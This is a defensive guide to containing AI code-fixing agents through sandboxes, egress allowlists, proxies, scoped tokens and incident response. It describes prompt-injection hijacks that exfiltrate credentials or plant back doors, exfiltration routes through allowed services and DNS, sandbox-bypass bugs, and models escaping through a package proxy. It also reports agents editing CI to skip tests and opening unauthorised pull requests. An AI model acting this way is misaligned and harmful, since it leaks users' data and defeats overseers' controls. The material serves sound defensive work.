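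2. The script can still hand its request to a proxy on the host, through a socket that is the container's only way out. A program that ignores the proxy settings can't connect at all.
3. The proxy compares `collect.example` with the allowlist, finds no match, refuses the request and logs it.
4. If the name had been on the list, the proxy would have opened an encrypted tunnel to the server. A proxy that decrypts traffic would first have checked the request's contents.

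Each point gives the operator different information:

| Point | What the operator can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The name | What the program will send |
| Firewall that filters by numerical address | The address and port | Which of several sites at that address the program wants |
| Proxy without decryption | The name the program gives, the time and the amount of data | The page, the account and the contents |
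| Proxy with decryption | The full address, the key, the contents, and whether the request is a download or an upload | The meaning of data that the sender has encoded or disguised |

Some systems that block outside connections still allow DNS lookups. *Egress-locked Managed Agent worker*, documentation from the small hosting company NodeOps, says that names still resolve under its restrictions and only the connection fails. This leaves a narrow gap, because a program can put a few characters of data into the name it looks up, and the query may reach a server the attacker runs.

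A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic also can't check whether the name it receives matches the site being requested. Many websites share the same delivery networks, so a program can give the proxy a permitted name and ask for a different site inside the encrypted request, a technique called domain fronting. Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections by name without decrypting them, and Anthropic refers teams that need to inspect traffic to a custom proxy.

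Decryption closes much of that gap, but it gives the proxy a readable copy of everything that passes through, including keys. An attacker who took over the proxy would get all of it.

A policy can also specify which programs may connect to each destination. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* describes a sandbox that allows a connection only if the same policy entry lists both the destination and the program connecting to it. The agent could then contact the model, but the image library's script could not. This doesn't help if planted text has hijacked the agent, since the agent is the permitted program.

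### What each stage has to contact

The table lists the destinations each stage needs for the upload fix, assuming a hosted model and a separate submission job.

| Stage | Agent | Other software |
|---|---|---|
| Build | None, if ordinary software does the setup | The code host, a package mirror and perhaps an image registry, all for downloads only |
| Recon, dedupe and report | Model API | None, unless a separate job files the report in a tracker |
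| Find and verify | Model API | None for the program under test |
| Patch | Model API | None for the program under test |
| Submit | No agent | The code host, to push one branch and open one pull request |
| Tests on the pull request | No agent | The code host and package mirror, for downloads only |
| Deployment | No agent | The cloud provider, and perhaps an image registry |

The program under test never needs the model, but if it runs in the same container as the agent, it can usually use the agent's connection. A team can run the two in separate containers and give the program no outside connection.

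If the program needs a copy of a database or another service, the team can run it alongside the program on a private network with no route to the internet.

### Fetching packages before the agent starts

Most of the destinations in the table are needed for downloads during setup. As in the build stage of Anthropic's harness, the operator can finish those downloads first, save a snapshot, and then cut every connection except the one to the model API, which goes through a local proxy.

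Running the existing tests during setup shows whether anything is missing while it is still easy to download. Anthropic also recommends keeping local copies of the packages so that later builds don't need network access.

Setup still runs other people's code with the network on. A malicious install script could send out anything it can read, so the setup environment should contain no secrets except a temporary download credential, and preferably not even that. One way to do this is to download the private code and packages in a separate job, then build them offline.

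A fix may also need a package that isn't in the snapshot. If the flaw is in the image library itself, the agent has to test a newer version. It can request the version it needs and stop. An ordinary program then checks the request, downloads that version and prepares a new snapshot. This adds a delay but keeps the agent offline.

If such requests are frequent, the company can run a read-only package mirror, an internal server that lets the agent download packages but not upload them. A mirror may hold only the packages someone has already copied to it, or it may act as a proxy and fetch missing ones from the public registry on request. A proxy is more convenient, but it connects untrusted code to a server that can reach the internet. According to OpenAI's report, models in one of its security evaluations got onto the internet in July 2026 through the internal service that supplied their packages,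 then broke into systems at Hugging Face. The incident is strong evidence that a package proxy is part of the security boundary.

A company should therefore patch and monitor its mirror as carefully as its firewall. The mirror should be able to contact only the registries it copies from. It should be separate from any server where the company publishes its own packages, so that taking over the mirror doesn't let an attacker send altered software to users.

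### Why an allowed destination is also a way out

Many useful services accept uploads as well as downloads:

| Destination | Why a fixer might contact it | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Code host | To download code or submit a patch | In an issue, a public repository or a shared snippet |
| Package registry | To download a library | In a package that someone publishes |
| Model API | To run the agent | In a file uploaded to another customer's account |
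| Error-logging service | To report crashes | In an error report sent to another account |

An attacker can put a key for their own account in the planted text, so these routes stay open even if the company removes its own credentials from the sandbox.

Ready-made allowlists often include such services. Docker's *Policies* describes a standard option called Balanced, which permits model providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. That's sensible for a general coding agent, but a fixer with a good snapshot needs only the model provider. Apache Magpie's own allowlist includes GitHub and a broad group of Google services, and the sandbox won't block uploads to them, according to its guide.

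Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com may let data out. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, a post by the security vendor Formal, makes a similar point about a container template for Claude Code. The template's firewall allows traffic to GitHub, the npm package registry and several other services, but it filters by IP address, so it can't distinguish a package download from an upload. Formal recommends inspecting the requests themselves.

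Inspecting requests lets a team allow only part of a service. Docker's rules can match the method, path and query of an HTTP request, so a team could allow downloads from a registry and refuse uploads. A download request can still contain data in its URL, but that data goes to the registry's operator, and the attacker may be unable to read it.

Access to code hosts is harder to restrict. An open-source project by zdavison permits only two sections of GitHub's interface, plus the addresses Git uses to fetch and push. But one section covers every repository the token can access, and the other is GraphQL, which Claude used to post outside its permitted repositories in Haulos's test. The proxy therefore needs to check which repository each request concerns, as well as the request's path.

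Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a stricter proxy for the web version of Claude Code. The proxy checks the contents of each Git operation before adding the real token, for instance to make sure that a push goes only to the configured branch. It can therefore restrict pushes by branch, which GitHub's tokens can't do. If a separate job submits the patch, the fixer needs no connection to the code host while the agent runs.

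#### Limiting the amount of data

A proxy can also limit how much a task sends, even if it can't decrypt the traffic. This protects large codebases better than it protects secrets. Suppose a repository has 30,000 lines averaging 40 characters, a token is 40 characters long and the limit is 100,000 characters per task:

Repository: 30,000 × 40 = 1,200,000 characters, or 12 times the limit

Tokens that fit within the limit: 100,000 ÷ 40 = 2,500

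Compression would let an attacker send more of the code within a limit on outbound data, and repeated tasks would let them send it in pieces. The limit is also hard to apply to the model API, since the agent has to send the model a lot of code to do its job.

### The missed path through Anthropic's own API

The leak from Claude Cowork went through Anthropic's own API, which the product's allowlist had to include. The proxy checked each request's destination, as Anthropic had designed it to, so it let a user's documents through to the attacker's account.

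Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe places. It now thinks each entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits everything the services there can do. In simplified form, these two rules grant very different capabilities:

```text
allow  api.anthropic.com                    # any request, including file uploads
allow  POST api.anthropic.com/v1/messages   # only requests to the model
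```

The second rule alone would not have fully fixed the problem, because a request to a model can sometimes cause the provider's servers to fetch a web page, and that traffic never passes through the customer's proxy.

Anthropic's repaired proxy rejects keys that don't belong to the session and also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request.

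A fixer can run the same checks more safely if each container has its own socket to a proxy on the host. The proxy can then identify which task sent a request, and code that takes over the container still can't alter the proxy. The proxy should replace or reject any key that arrives with a request. If it only added the company's key when none was present, an attacker's key would still get through.

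Logs are less useful for detecting this kind of attack. Anthropic notes that when planted text steers an agent into leaking data, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request. To spot the Cowork leak, an investigator would have needed a record of which account received the files.

Even with network limits, the model provider receives whatever code the agent reads. Anthropic's documentation says isolation doesn't change what goes to the model. A company that can't accept this has to run a model on its own machines or keep the most sensitive code away from the agent.

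### The empty allowlist that didn't block traffic

A network limit may fail because the software doesn't enforce it. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime is an open-source tool that limits a program's access to files and the network without a container. Its strictest network setting, an allowlist with no domains, should have blocked all outside traffic. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the tool didn't properly enforce the network sandbox under that setting, so code inside could make outside requests.

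Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug, which affected every earlier version. The public advisory followed on 4 December 2025. Claude Code's network sandbox had the same problem until an update on 26 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. Teams that still use an older copy, perhaps inside a saved image, remain exposed.

*CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the bug a low severity score of 1.8. The bug leaks nothing by itself, because an attacker must first run code in the sandbox or control the agent. But a code-fixing agent runs untrusted code as part of its job, so a team that relied on this limit had more reason to worry than one would expect from the score.

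SecurityWeek reports a second flaw that could have let an attacker bypass Claude Code's network sandbox. Aonan Guan, the researcher who found it, says Anthropic patched it without an announcement. If vendors fix such flaws quietly, teams need to update without waiting for a warning.

An empty list can also mean different things in different products. In NodeOps' system, an empty list permits all outgoing traffic by design. Moving an unchanged configuration from one product to another could therefore remove the limit.

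The safest response is to test the limit from inside the environment before each task. An ordinary program can try to reach the model API, which should succeed, and an outside server the company controls, which should fail. It should try the server by name and by IP address, and check whether DNS lookups can leave the environment. If any result is wrong, the harness shouldn't start the agent. This test takes a few seconds and would have exposed the empty-allowlist bug.

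### What Copilot's firewall covers

GitHub lists leaked code and secrets among the risks of Copilot cloud agent, and its main protection against them is a firewall that limits the agent's internet access. The firewall is on by default. If it blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, which helps a team tell a missing package from something suspicious.

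GitHub's documentation lists three limits on what the firewall covers:

- It applies only to programs that the agent starts through its Bash tool. MCP servers, which give the model extra tools, are outside it, and so are programs started by the repository's setup steps.
- It works only inside the GitHub Actions environment.
- Sophisticated attacks may get past it.

GitHub therefore warns customers not to treat the firewall as a comprehensive security solution. These limits come from the firewall's design, so customers can't install a fixed version as they can for the sandbox-runtime bug.

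Leaving setup steps outside the firewall lets them download packages before the agent starts, but a malicious change to the setup file, once merged, would also run with open network access. If an MCP server can fetch web pages or post messages, a hijacked agent can use it to send data that the firewall would otherwise have blocked. A team should set separate limits for each server or remove those the fixer doesn't need.

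The default allowlist is broad, covering the package registries of a dozen programming languages, operating-system packages, container registries, certificate authorities and the hosts for browser downloads. Copilot can also always reach the GitHub hosts it needs. A company with its own package mirror can turn off the default list and permit only the mirror. An entry for a domain permits all its subdomains, so an entry for a full web address is narrower.

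Since April 2026, an organisation's owners have been able to set these rules for every repository at once, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). They can also stop individual repositories from adding destinations. But by default, each repository still has its own settings, including whether the firewall is on. Copilot's code reviewer has separate settings, so tightening the rules for the coding agent doesn't tighten them for the reviewer.

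Claude Code's sandbox has a similar gap. According to Anthropic, it restricts shell commands, but the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) operate directly on the user's machine. Running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine applies the same limits to them. Apache Magpie suggests another option, a firewall on the machine itself with the same allowlist as the sandbox, which also covers commands that run outside the sandbox.

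For agents in the cloud, Anthropic recommends a private network without an internet gateway and a cloud firewall that blocks everything except the proxy. If the agent's own sandbox fails to enforce its rules, as sandbox-runtime did, the cloud firewall still applies.

### Data that leaves in the patch

A hijacked agent could leak a password by putting it in a test file, or private code by copying it into a comment, because the patch has to leave the sandbox. No network rule would stop this, since the harness collects the patch and another job submits it.

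The patch can leak only what the agent was able to read. If the upload fixer has no secrets and can read only one repository, a patch to that repository can reveal little to people who can already read the code. The danger is greater if the fixer has also read private design documents or bug reports, or if the patch goes to a public repository.

On a public repository, anyone can read a branch as soon as someone pushes it, so reviewing it before the merge is too late to stop a leak. The harness should hold the patch and the pull request's description until a scanner has checked both for secrets. If the agent had access to anything confidential, a person should also read both before the push.

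## How do these limits work together when something goes wrong?

### PatchPilot at Form3

Form3, a payments-technology company, uses an agent, PatchPilot, to fix known vulnerabilities across thousands of repositories. The agent edits code but has no credential that would let it push the changes. Johner (2026) explains in *We Gave an Agent Production Code Access and Then Tried to Sleep* how Form3 chose this design after its security team asked whether PatchPilot was automation or "a supply chain incident waiting to happen."

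Ordinary dependency bots missed many of Form3's flaws. A vulnerable package may be in a container's base image and not be listed in the repository's own files. One update can also force others. A newer version of the Go programming language, for instance, may need a newer code checker, whose rules reject code that used to pass.

PatchPilot splits the work between an ordinary program, the controller, and the agents it starts. The controller scans the container images that Form3 ships, finds the repository that builds each one and downloads a copy. It gives an agent the list of vulnerabilities and asks for the smallest change that fixes them. The agent edits the files, builds the image and scans it again. The controller then checks for stray files, pushes the change, opens a pull request and watches the tests. If the tests fail, the controller starts an agent again with the test logs, and after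 a set number of failed repairs it hands the problem to a person. A person must also approve and merge every pull request.

In its threat model, Form3 assumes that attackers can plant instructions in source code, migration guides, release notes, vulnerability advisories and test logs. The prompt lists the folders the agent should distrust, and the team tests PatchPilot on repositories that contain planted instructions. But Johner doesn't consider prompt injection solved and relies mainly on keeping the write credentials in the controller.

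The two parts also need different network rules. The controller contacts a few predictable services, such as GitHub, while the services the agent needs depend on the programming language it is working in. AI Engineer's *Giving a Patching Agent Production Access Without Giving It the Keys* (2026), a written version of Johner's talk, describes a design in which one process on the host handles all the agent's outgoing traffic and checks the destination's name, address and port.

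For a time, PatchPilot's isolation had a serious flaw. In production, Form3 gave the agent access to the host's Docker socket so it could build container images to test its patches. A hijacked agent could have used the socket to take over the host and, if the controller ran there too, obtain the controller's write token. Form3 stopped giving the agent this access and designed a replacement that puts the agent and its own Docker daemon inside a Firecracker virtual machine. Johner described that design as still in its infancy.

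The human approval may also be weaker than it sounds. One pull request changed about 70,000 lines after the agent had updated only a few packages, and no reviewer can read that much carefully. Most of those lines were probably copies of outside code. An ordinary program could download the same package versions and confirm that the copies match, leaving the reviewer only the lines the agent wrote.

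Johner shows one successful fix, in which the agent updated a base image and removed two old version settings that the new image had made unnecessary. Johner would probably have missed that step. But the talk gives no counts of pull requests, merges, reverted fixes or blocked injections, so it is weak evidence of how well the design contains failures. An open-source tool is also called PatchPilot, though its README doesn't mention Form3. It cut the fixable vulnerabilities in one repository from 22 to 0, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PatchPilot* (2026), but a scanner's count doesn't show whether the fixes removed any features.

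### One design for 300 repositories

Consider again the company whose fixer held a 90-day token for 300 repositories. A safer design for the upload fix would have five steps:

| Step | What happens | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | An agent finds the flaw and produces a malformed file that demonstrates it | A copy of one repository and a connection to the model |
| Patch | In a new virtual machine, an agent edits the function and adds a test | The same, with no secrets |
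| Validate | In another new virtual machine, ordinary software applies the patch to clean code, then runs the original tests, the malformed file and a set of harmless files; a separate agent tries to get around the fix | The same, with no secrets |
| Submit | An ordinary program checks the patch for secrets and restricted files, pushes it to one branch and opens a draft pull request | A one-hour token for one repository |
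| Merge | Tests run without secrets, and someone other than the person who requested the fix approves it | GitHub's branch protection applies |

Companies already run systems that resemble parts of this design. According to Chainguard's *This Shit is Hard*, the company creates one small virtual machine for each patch job, and these machines contain undisclosed flaws, working exploits and unreleased patches. A sandbox without credentials therefore still needs its network limits, because it holds other information worth stealing.

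*Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, by Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues, describes a similar service that Cloudflare has built for its customers. The model can't apply the patches it proposes. Before each tool call runs, software outside the model checks it against a policy, and the same software stops the workflow if a patch fails a check. Cloudflare's staff then validate the patch, and the customer decides whether to use it. If the customer authorises it, Cloudflare also deploys a firewall rule that blocks requests to the flawed code, which makes a slow review less dangerous.

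The five-step design concentrates risk in the submission program, which can request tokens for every repository where the company has installed the fixer's app. The company should therefore install the app only on the repositories in the current batch, keep the submission program small, and never run a model or a project's code on the same machine as that program.

### Three failures in the upload fix

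#### A wrong patch

Suppose the agent again makes the upload function reject every file over ten megabytes, and the patch passes the project's tests. The token, the sandbox and the network rules can't stop this kind of mistake.

Validation is the first limit that can catch the mistake, but only if its harmless files include a large one. Otherwise, the patch reaches a reviewer, who may notice the new size limit. If the reviewer misses it too, customers can't upload large files until someone complains and the company reverts the merge.

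#### A hijacked agent

Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in the image library's documentation for the agent to collect credentials and send them to `collect.example`. The sandbox contains no credentials, so the theft fails even without the network rules. If someone had left the submission token there by mistake, the attacker could push to any unprotected branch of one repository for up to an hour.

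The agent might then try to send out the source code. The proxy refuses the connection and logs it. If the proxy failed, the attacker would get one repository's code and a working exploit for a flaw the company hasn't patched yet, and no later limit could undo the leak.

A more patient attacker would have the agent write a back door into the patch. Validation may well miss it, and the submission program has to accept changes to ordinary source code, so the reviewer is the first limit likely to stop the attack. If the reviewer approves the patch, the back door runs wherever the company deploys the patched software, with all of that software's access.

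PatchPilot's retry loop would help this attacker. Each failed test run sends new logs to an agent, which can use them to adjust the patch. The five-step design should therefore allow only a few retries and start each one in a new environment.

#### An overreaching agent

An agent can also go too far while trying to finish its task. Suppose one of the project's tests fails for an unrelated reason, and the agent edits the CI/CD workflow to skip that test. The first limit to apply is the submission program's check for restricted files, which rejects the whole patch.

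If the company forgot to restrict workflow files, the program pushes the edit. The changed workflow may then run before anyone has reviewed it, with access to any secret available to that branch. The damage is small if the company reserves its deployment secrets for the main branch.

The network allowlist would stop an agent that tried to open a pull request on a public project, as OpenAI's model did. If the allowlist permitted GitHub by mistake, the agent would still lack a token to open the pull request.

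### Fixing 25 repositories one at a time

Suppose 25 of the 300 repositories need a fix. The submission program handles them one at a time and requests a new one-hour token for each:

25 repositories × 1 hour = 25 repository-hours

Only one repository is writable at any moment. The original token exposed 648,000 repository-hours. If the company instead gave the fixer access to all 25 repositories for the 25 hours, the exposure would be:

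25 repositories × 25 hours = 625 repository-hours

Agents can prepare and validate the patches in parallel because those steps don't need a write token. The submission program can also revoke each token once it has opened the pull request. If each token is active for two minutes, the total exposure falls to 50 repository-minutes.

Revoking the token early is worthwhile because attackers can do a lot in an hour. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a family of web-development libraries. At such speeds, limiting the token to one repository protects the company more than shortening the token's life from a day to an hour.

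None of these figures covers what happens after a merge, when a bad change to a shared library could still reach all 200 services that import it. To slow its spread, the company can pin each service to a specific version of the library, then move a few services at a time to the new one.

A delay of this kind helped protect Aqua Security's commercial products when attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, the scanner it maintains, in March 2026. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the malicious version never entered the commercial edition because that edition uses a separate copy of the code, which lags behind the open-source version and goes through a security review. The delay would also hold back a genuine fix, so urgent patches need a faster route with extra reviewers.

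### Noticing a failure

The fixer should have its own GitHub account that no other automation uses. In the Trivy attack, the intruder used a service account called aqua-bot to start the project's release process. A release from an account that only submits patches should trigger an alert, while one from an account that often handles releases may not look unusual. The author's name on a commit isn't enough to identify who made it, because the intruder also made commits under the names of two other GitHub users.

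Logs need to come from outside the agent's environment. GitHub says its Agentic Workflows record network destinations at the firewall, model requests at the proxy and tool calls at a separate gateway. PatchPilot has each agent write a short review of what went wrong and which tools it lacked. Johner finds these reviews useful for spotting missing permissions and confusing repositories, but a hijacked agent could write anything in them.

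A successful run can hide an attack. The malicious Trivy component stole secrets first and then performed the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. A company should therefore look for actions that the fixer never needs to take, such as:

- a connection attempt to a destination outside the allowlist
- a token request for a repository with no open task
- a push to any branch other than the one for the current fix
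- a patch that changes a restricted file
- a release, a new repository or a change to access rules by the fixer's account

Rate limits give people time to respond to these alarms. Besides capping pull requests per run, the company with 25 repositories could have its submission program wait for each pull request to pass its tests before sending the next. The program could also stop after two rejections in a row.

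The company also needs a stop control, ideally a single command that halts new tasks, prevents the submission program from requesting tokens and blocks merges from the fixer's account. It has to work through the harness and GitHub's settings, since a hijacked agent may ignore an instruction to stop. It should also preserve the existing sandboxes for investigators.

### What to do first

*Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) explains why revoking a stolen token immediately, as many teams do, can make matters worse. In August 2026, attackers compromised a widely used group of npm packages called keyv and cacheable. Their software stole tokens and left a program on the victim's machine that tested the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds. If the token stopped working, the program ran whatever command the attackers had prepared. In a similar attack in May, the program deleted the user's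 home folder, according to the internet company Akamai.

Disconnecting the machine from the network avoids the trap, because the program never receives GitHub's message that the token has stopped working. It also stops further leaks. For a suspected hijacking, the company can follow this order, which adapts Marinho's advice to a fixing pipeline:

1. Stop the fixer, and pause merges, releases and deployments. This prevents the damage from spreading while people investigate.
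2. Disconnect the affected sandboxes, runners and computers, but leave them switched on. Shutting them down would erase evidence in their memory.
3. Save the logs, disk snapshots and suspicious files before cleaning destroys them.
4. Rebuild the affected runners, and clean or rebuild the other machines. This removes any program that is waiting for a token to fail or could steal its replacement.
5. Revoke every credential that the affected machines could read, and only then create new ones. Check that each old credential has stopped working.
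6. Revert the bad commits and restore any release labels that the attacker moved. If the attacker still had a working token, they could undo these repairs.
7. Check every package released since the attack began, withdraw the bad ones and tell users which secrets to replace.

The company may have to revoke a stolen token earlier if an attacker is using it from another machine. This is fairly safe once the infected machines are offline, as long as nobody reconnects them before they are clean. The trap is a greater danger to developers' laptops than to disposable runners, which contain few files that anyone would miss. The software company Infinum prepared for the May attack by scanning all its computers centrally. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes its plan to disconnect and copy any infected machine before replacing secrets.

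Investigators should be careful how they open the affected code. The attackers behind the keyv compromise had also added settings that ran their software when someone opened the project's folder in a coding agent or editor, even if that person installed nothing.

The attacks on Trivy show why a company should revoke all its credentials together. Attackers stole a privileged token in late February. Trivy's maintainers replaced credentials around 1 March but missed some, and the attackers returned on 19 March to publish the malicious version. The maintainers contained that attack within about three hours, but the attackers came back on 22 March, published more malicious software and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* says the attackers may have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials during the first replacement.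 Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* therefore advises companies to revoke all the old credentials before they issue new ones.

If a patch is wrong but there is no sign of an attacker, the company can skip most of this. It should pause the fixer, revert the merge, redeploy and look for the same mistake in other patches from the batch. If the reverted patch had closed a serious flaw, the company also needs a temporary defence, such as a firewall rule, until it has a better fix.

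#### Checking released packages

Rizwan explains that after the theft of Cline's publishing token, its developers downloaded every version of the command-line tool published during the original period of exposure, unpacked each one and compared its files with the source code for that version. They also matched every release of the editor extension to a recorded run of their publishing workflow.

A matching record doesn't prove that a release is safe. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45321* reports that the malicious TanStack packages went out under the project's real publishing identity and that the publishing workflow was unchanged. One malicious keyv release carried a valid certificate of how it was built, because the normal workflow had built code that was already malicious. Marinho notes that the library's own code was unmodified and the attack was in the package settings and two added files. The company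 therefore has to check both that each package matches its source and that a trusted person approved everything in that source.

### A small team's design and a large organisation's

A team with a few repositories can get most of the protection from GitHub's existing features. A large organisation needs more automation because it can't watch every run.

| Part | Small team | Large organisation |
|---|---|---|
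| Agent's environment | A fresh GitHub-hosted runner without secrets | A virtual machine for each patch, with a package mirror |
| Validation | The project's tests and a careful reviewer | A separate environment, several exploits and a second agent |
| Submission | GitHub's separate job, with one draft pull request per run | A central program that requests a token for each repository |
| Merge | A protected main branch and one independent approval | The same, with required owners for sensitive files and gradual releases |
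| Logs | GitHub's own records | Central copies that the fixer can't change, with automatic alarms |
| Stop control | Written steps for disabling the workflow and removing the app | One command, which staff practise using |

The small team's version adds little delay. Keeping write access away from the agent takes one extra job per run, according to GitHub. The team also has to keep secrets out of the workflow that tests the agent's pull requests and change any script that depends on those secrets.

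Human review takes far longer than applying the technical limits. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) estimates that a developer needs one to eight hours to evaluate each vulnerability report. At that rate, 25 reports would take 25 to 200 hours, before anyone reviews a patch. Removing the technical limits would save very little of that time.

The large organisation's engineers also have to update images, package mirrors and allowlists, and repair whatever breaks when they replace a credential. The security company BoostSecurity reports that when Trivy's maintainers replaced one token in February, six scheduled runs of a related job failed in a row, apparently because the job still depended on the old token. Johner adds that most tools for isolating agents are still in beta, and that companies need additional software to create and manage the sandboxes.

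A large organisation can start before it has built everything. Cloudflare begins each customer's service with a single application, and a company could likewise begin with one repository that few other programs import. It could practise using the stop control and replacing every credential there, then add repositories as long as its reviewers can keep up. A small team can put off the package mirror, the second agent and the central alarms, but it should separate the write token from the agent from the start, because a hijacked agent that holds the token can push code before anyone on the team has seen the patch.
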